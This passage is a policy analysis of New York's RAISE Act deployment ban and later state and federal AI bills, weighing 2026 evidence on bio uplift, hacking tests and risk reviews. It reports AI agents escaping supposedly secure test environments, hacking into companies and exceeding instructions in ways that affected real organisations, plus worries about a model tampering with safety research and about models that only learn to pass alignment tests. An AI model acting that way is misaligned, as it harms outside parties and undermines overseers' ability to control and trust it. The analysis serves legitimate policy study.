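Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

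A developer would have presented the trial's result as evidence that AI barely helps novices. The attorney general's expert could have answered that too few people finished for the trial to prove much. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The trial didn't test safety classifiers, because the models ran without them. This makes the result somewhat more reassuring about the 2025 models, which would presumably have helped participants no more with classifiers on. But Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models were better and participants had received only four hours of training in using AI. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended, and companies had released newer models by then. A developer that wanted such evidence before every launch would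 have had to wait months.

The trial also did not measure the chance of a biological attack without AI, which a court would have needed to know. Suppose AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed in such an attack. If the chance of an attack without AI is 1 in 10,000 a year, AI adds 4 in 100,000, but if it is 1 in 10 million, AI adds only 4 in 100 million. The chance without AI depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and what else stops them, and nobody can run a trial to measure that.

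Expert testimony might not have filled the gap. Before the results were known, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the core tasks. If a lawsuit had come to court before the study, the judge would probably have heard similar predictions and had little reason to doubt them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It bases this on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that the company's precautions would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

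METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR ran no tests of its own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But they attributed it mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

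Both sides could have quoted this in court. The attorney general had the burden of proof and the independent reviewers also thought the risk was low, so the developer would probably have won. If the burden had been on the developer, the same review might have kept the model off the market. The reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk was low would also have needed rechecking for each more capable model.

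METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI might speed up research enough to threaten international security, followed a similar pattern. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August report, METR got extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold that the company had defined itself. The private data let METR say more, but it still couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed that threshold.

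### A hacking test the models kept passing

After Mythos Preview's success in April, AISI built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

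Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. If its true success rate on this network were only 78%, it would have had about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result is unusually well established for a frontier model, but it concerns a single network. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

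The security company Irregular got a more mixed result when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In a lawsuit, each side could have hired an expert to emphasize whichever of the two evaluations helped its case.

Evidence about hacking did arrive early enough to affect the releases. In August, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in its own framework. One way to meet that threshold is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal (OpenAI). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the rating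 in September and released the model with restrictions including stricter isolation and monitoring. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, shortly before its release, and concluded that the results supported a "Critical" rating for both models. It published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the release, so the attorney general would have needed to get them from OpenAI or AISI to use them before the release.

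The finding that the models worked alone would have been the most useful to a New York court, because the passed bill counted harm from hacking only if a model acted with no meaningful human intervention. The court would have learned almost nothing about how likely the publicly available models were to cause harm, because AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. AISI warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results did not reflect performance with safeguards on.

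But if a developer had planned to publish such a model's weights, the test would have been much closer to real conditions, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The developer could not have relied on the model's filters, though the attorney general would still have had to show how likely people were to use the model for a billion-dollar theft or a deadly attack.

### Models used only inside a company

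The passed bill's definition of "deploy" covered a developer's own use of a model, so a court might have had to judge the risk long before any customer got access. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. Before giving staff access, it held a 24-hour review for the first time, to check that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems.

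Anthropic was presumably still using the model in late March, during the eight days when the ban appears to have been in force. The ban could have applied if that use was sufficiently connected to New York and went beyond testing and developing the model. There is no public sign that the attorney general looked into it. Since Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risks as low, she would have needed strong evidence of her own.

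A misaligned model may be more dangerous when its developer uses it internally than when customers use it. In its August risk report, Anthropic considered a catastrophe from customers' use unlikely compared with one from its own use, at least for misalignment that it already knew about or that appears only in certain situations. That July, Anthropic had not released its most capable model at all.

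The danger described in Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview shows why the ban would have been hard to apply. Anthropic worried that a model with powerful access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. That could make a later disaster more likely without directly hurting anyone. The attorney general would have had to show that such tampering could lead to critical harm as the bill defined it.

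Failures during testing provide some of the best evidence about how models behave inside a company, even though the passed bill did not treat testing as deployment. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Mythos 5, the model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

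After such incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 test records found three cases in which models had gained access to other organizations' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. A judge considering that model in the spring would not have heard about the incident, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

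### Weighing the benefits

| Evidence from 2026 | What the model can do | Likelihood of harm with safeguards on | Whether the benefits justify the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, restricted release | Strong evidence on hacking | Not estimated for hacking | Anthropic's own judgment |
| Fable 5, general release | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Mostly Anthropic's own assessment | Anthropic's own judgment |
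| Hong and colleagues' trial | Modest, uncertain help for novices | Not tested | Not studied |
| METR's October review | Too limited to make a catastrophe likely | Best guess is "low" | Not studied |
| AISI's Zero Energy tests | Strong evidence on hacking | Not tested | Not studied |

The last column is nearly empty because no experiment can determine how much risk is worth accepting. Evaluators could still do more to measure the benefits. Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of vulnerabilities was a benefit, but its size depends on how many of them software companies fixed and how many would otherwise have been found and used by criminals.

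A court could have made the question easier by comparing the release with a realistic alternative. Anthropic's restricted release, for example, gave defenders a head start without offering the model to every potential attacker. If a competitor had released a similar model to everyone at once, the attorney general could have argued that a few months of limited access would have preserved most of the benefits and avoided much of the danger. The Hand formula calls for this kind of comparison, and she would not have had to show that the model did more harm than good.

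### Two readings of the same evidence

A skeptic would conclude that nobody can yet judge these risks well enough to base a $10 million penalty on that judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She writes that it is hard to tell whether models have merely learned to do well on alignment tests, and hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgments, and that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations.

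Even the measurements of hacking ability soon went out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer".

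One argument that the risk could be judged before deployment is that developers already make these decisions with the same imperfect evidence. Anthropic recognized the danger of Mythos Preview before offering it to anyone outside the company, and OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. If managers can decide that a model is too dangerous for general release, a judge who hears experts from both sides might be able to as well. The ban also didn't require a precise probability, and some cases would have been much clearer than others.

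The argument that risk could be judged before deployment is persuasive for a highly capable model released with weak safeguards or none. For a model like Fable 5, whose substantial safeguards outsiders had barely tested, the opposing argument is stronger. The attorney general would probably have lost a lawsuit over such a model even if it was too dangerous, because she would have had to prove a risk that neither the developer nor independent reviewers could measure.

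## Later bills that would restrict deployment again

Gounardes introduced two bills on May 15, 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amended act. One of them used the word "unreasonable" again, in an instruction to a state agency. In late October he introduced a larger bill called RAISE Act 2.0. In Washington, members of both parties worked on proposals that would let the federal government stop a model's release and would override at least part of New York's law. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

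### Minimum standards written by the state

The first of the May bills, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), would order DIGIT, the office that will run the amended act, to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028. The regulations would set minimum standards for large frontier developers' frameworks "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill is about a page long and leaves almost everything to DIGIT. The office would have to consider industry best practices, national and international standards, and other states' laws. It would also have to seek comments from academics, the attorney general, civil society groups and developers, and review the regulations every year.

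Under this bill, DIGIT could require safeguards to block at least 99% of harmful requests for any model that gives novices substantial help with pathogens. The company in the earlier example, whose safeguards blocked 92% when its own framework required only 90%, would then have to raise its minimum, and releasing the model at 92% would break its framework.

The bill has no penalties of its own, but those in the amended act would probably apply. The act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, from a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" or to follow its framework. A framework below the state's minimum would presumably not be compliant.

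The attorney general would no longer have to prove that a particular release was unreasonably risky, only that the framework fell short of a rule or that the company had broken the framework. DIGIT would already have answered the harder question of how much risk to allow across the industry. A developer could challenge the rule, but New York courts usually uphold a regulation that the legislature authorized and that has a rational basis.

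This approach works only for dangers the office has anticipated. If a model met every standard but turned out to be dangerous in some new way, deploying it would be lawful, whereas the 2025 prohibition could have applied to it.

### Audits in New York and Illinois

The second May bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would require a large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, whether the framework needed more detail, whether the developer's redactions were proper, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the evidence. The developer would have to show the verifier its unredacted documents and couldn't make payment depend on the result. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by DIGIT could do the work.

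This is stronger than the audit that legislators dropped in June 2025 because the state would control who is qualified. But it is also weaker, because the new verifier would mainly compare the company's conduct with the company's own promises, while the 2025 auditor would have checked compliance with all the requirements, including the deployment ban. In the 92% example, the verifier would report that the developer had followed its framework and told the truth.

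The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report. The attorney general and DIGIT could read the full report on request, but the bill would exempt it from New York's public records law.

Different people appear to have drafted the two May bills. If both passed as printed, the General Business Law would contain two sections numbered 1430.

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement, SB 315, which Senator Wiener's office describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a description that does not include a ban on risky releases. An auditor's criticism might embarrass a company into delaying a launch, but that is a much weaker restriction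 than a court order.

### RAISE Act 2.0

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) reports that Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the new bill (S10731) at the end of October. They argued that recent incidents involving AI systems showed the need for stronger oversight.

The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. This partly returns to the 2025 idea of measuring companies by their spending, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could not avoid the heavier duties. The new threshold is still much higher. A company that had spent $300 million on computing for frontier models would have been a large developer under the passed bill but might fall outside the new one.

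Covered developers would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research they had automated, including whether they were using models to develop later ones faster. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in their ability to automate research. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that the quarterly reports would cover computing resources and that the bill would require a risk assessment every 90 days.

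Frequent assessments make sense because the technology changes quickly. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by about half in 90 days and almost sixfold in a year. An annual audit could therefore describe a company whose models have since become far more capable.

The state would license independent "frontier examiners" to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode, told StateScoop that the state needed experts who could question companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review.

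These examiners could apparently check whether a developer had kept its promises and, unlike the verifiers in S. 10373, also disagree with its conclusion about risk. A critical report could give the attorney general independent evidence before a release, so she would not have to rely on the developer's own tests.

Two of the bill's provisions could restrict a model directly. DIGIT could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, which could mean restricting a model's deployment in New York.

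The published accounts of these powers don't mention an unreasonable-risk test. StateScoop reports that DIGIT could limit computing "when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks", while BKReader reports that regulators could act when "serious risks arise". Those two triggers could lead to different results. If a company's models have posed the same small but material risk for a year, a cap on computing might well be necessary to reduce that risk, even though no new risk has arisen.

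Neither version requires weighing a model's benefits against its dangers, as a judge deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable" probably would have done. Read literally, the necessity test might let DIGIT impose a cap even if most people would find the remaining risk acceptable. If the new bill uses the amended act's definition of catastrophic risk, that would limit DIGIT somewhat, because the risk has to be foreseeable and material.

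To restrict deployment, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge, as she would have under the 2025 prohibition. DIGIT, however, would make the first decision about computing itself. If the ordinary rules for challenging state agencies applied, the company would then have to convince a court that the decision lacked a rational basis. If the evidence were as uncertain as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, the state might lose a case over deployment but win one over computing.

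A limit on training would also cover conduct that the 2025 prohibition did not. After an escape during testing like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, DIGIT could in principle restrict the developer's computing until the developer fixed the problem.

It is less clear that New York could enforce the limit. A company training a model in Texas would probably argue that an office in Albany has no authority over computers there. DIGIT would also need staff who could judge how much computing to allow.

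The bill's penalties could be far larger than those in the passed bill. BKReader reports a maximum of $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for later ones. A first violation could therefore reach the passed bill's $10 million maximum after ten days and $365 million after a year.

On November 2, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. S10456 had been in the Committee on Internet and Technology since May. New York bills lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends, so unless both houses return to vote in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce all of them in January 2027. If a version passes, the governor could again ask for a chapter amendment in return for signing it.

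### Hochul and the "kill switch"

In September 2026, Hochul suggested that the state could look into an AI "kill switch." Such a rule would require developers to be able to stop a model but would not specify when they must stop it, so her suggestion was not a proposal to restore the deployment ban.

Spangler reports that kill switches had appeared in recent proposals by California's governor and in a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed in July. The bill would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. An inspector could test that ability by asking the company to demonstrate it, which is much easier than judging whether a model's risk is unreasonable.

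The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't switch off other people's copies. A kill-switch rule that covered those copies would in effect forbid publishing the weights, however safe the model was. If the rule exempted them, it would do nothing about a dangerous model once people had downloaded it.

Hochul had already restricted AI in July 2026, when she signed an executive order that paused construction of large data centers in the state for a year. In September she called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". She was evidently more willing to regulate the industry than when she proposed replacing the RAISE Act with a copy of SB 53. But Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, reports only that kill switches were something the state "could next consider". He also notes a new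 bill, the TERMINATOR Act, that would build on the amended act.

### The Senate negotiations

The strongest restriction on deployment under discussion in late 2026 was in a bill being negotiated in the U.S. Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the terms. Reuters learned them from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published the bill's text.

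The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, a decision the developer could challenge in federal court.

These two provisions resemble two in New York's passed bill. The duty of care, like the old requirement for "appropriate safeguards", concerns the developer's conduct. The blocking power, like the prohibition, concerns the model itself, so the government could block a model even if its developer had met the duty of care.

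The senators' proposal differs from New York's bill mainly in who has the burden of proof. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under that power, a developer with inconclusive tests would have to explain itself before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous, whereas in New York the attorney general would have had to make her case first.

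The burden in the later court case is harder to predict. If the usual rules for challenging federal agencies applied, a judge would ask whether the government had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, not decide independently whether the model was safe, which would favor the government. But Congress could write a stricter test, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

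They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said he aimed to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill were that narrow, it would leave out serious crimes committed by a model acting alone, which the New York prohibition covered. For instance, an autonomous theft of $1.2 billion could have been a critical harm in New York but would not involve a biological or nuclear threat.

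After canceling a session planned for before the August recess, Cruz said his committee might consider a bill in September. In October, the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. With two rival plans on the same subject, the committee still seemed some way from an agreement. The day she published her framework, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages.

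### The House draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The Institute for Law & AI says it resulted from months of intense negotiation between them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy and international standards among the proposal's many subjects.

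Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers of frontier models to take steps to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. These requirements seem much like SB 53's, but the draft would also give the federal government the power to halt a deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this power but objected that laboratories would still make the first decision.

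That objection is about timing, because if a developer may release a model unless the government intervenes, officials have to notice the danger and act quickly. They would be in roughly the position of New York's attorney general under the 2025 prohibition, except that they wouldn't first have to persuade a judge. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

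Companies have a reason to want such a power defined in law. The Institute for Law & AI considers an earlier federal decision against an AI company a serious problem, even if the decision was justified. It argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised a heavy-handed response, using authorities not designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process. A company in that position would be better off with a statute that specified who could block a release and how to appeal.

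### What federal law would leave of New York's

Both federal proposals would displace state laws. According to Law360, the House draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That would clearly cover RAISE Act 2.0's limit on the computing used for training.

The amended act is a closer case. Its frameworks and incident reports concern development as well as release, so a company could argue that much of the act was unenforceable. The old prohibition might have had a better chance of surviving, because it applied to deploying a model and specifically exempted training. Companies would have argued that a ban on releasing a model is aimed at the people who develop it, and the answer would depend on how the final federal law defined "development".

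The three-year period also matters for New York's May bills. If Congress passed the House draft in early 2027, the bar on state laws would last until early 2030, and DIGIT's July 2028 deadline for minimum standards would fall in the middle of that period.

The Senate draft would override state AI laws too, though the negotiators had not said publicly how far. If the override covered frontier safety in general, New York would lose its 72-hour reporting rule and its new office's role, but the federal government could block releases, a power New York's law no longer contains.

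Supporters of state regulation want to avoid that trade. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to set a strong minimum and let states go further. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They argued that models needed more examination before deployment, including internal deployment, which the 2025 prohibition had also covered.

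### Which proposals are clearer than the prohibition

| | Trigger | Who decides | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prohibition | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, if the attorney general sues | Once the developer deploys the model, or when it is about to | Injunction; up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| S10456 | A framework below the state's minimum standards | DIGIT writes the standards, and a court applies them | Before release, once the rules exist (due by July 2028) | Probably the amended act's penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
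| RAISE Act 2.0 | Catastrophic or "serious" risk | DIGIT for computing, a court for deployment | During training, or at deployment | Limits on computing; court orders; up to $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |
| House draft | Catastrophic risk | The developer first, then the federal government | After the developer's own decision | Order halting the deployment |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The federal government, with a challenge in federal court | Before release | Blocked release |

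S10456 best addresses the complaint that developers couldn't tell what the prohibition allowed. The phrase about unreasonable risk would guide DIGIT's rulemaking, and companies could read the resulting rules before launching a model. The rules would have to be specific, because a regulation that only required "adequate" safeguards would leave companies guessing again. But very specific rules might go out of date within months, as opponents of the 2025 bill warned about fixed documentation criteria, and an annual review may be too slow to prevent that.

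RAISE Act 2.0 and the power to block releases have vague triggers, but vagueness does less harm when an official has to give an order first. Under the 2025 prohibition, a company could owe $10 million for a release it had thought was legal. A company ordered to withdraw a model or stay under a computing limit knows what it has to do. Planning would still be difficult, because the company couldn't be sure that DIGIT would let it finish an expensive training run. And if the daily penalties in RAISE Act 2.0 applied to "dangerous activities" before anyone had ordered the company to stop, it could again be fined for misjudging the law, and the fines would be larger.

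The complaint about official discretion applies more strongly to both plans than to the 2025 prohibition, under which New York's attorney general would have needed a judge's agreement to stop a release. DIGIT could limit a company's computing, and federal officials could block its model, before a court reviewed the evidence. By the time a judge did so, a competitor might already have launched.

The Senate bill's duty of care is open to nearly the same vagueness objection, because "reasonable steps" is little clearer to a developer than "unreasonable risk" was. Federal testing could clarify the standard over time if the government's experts explained which results they considered acceptable and why.
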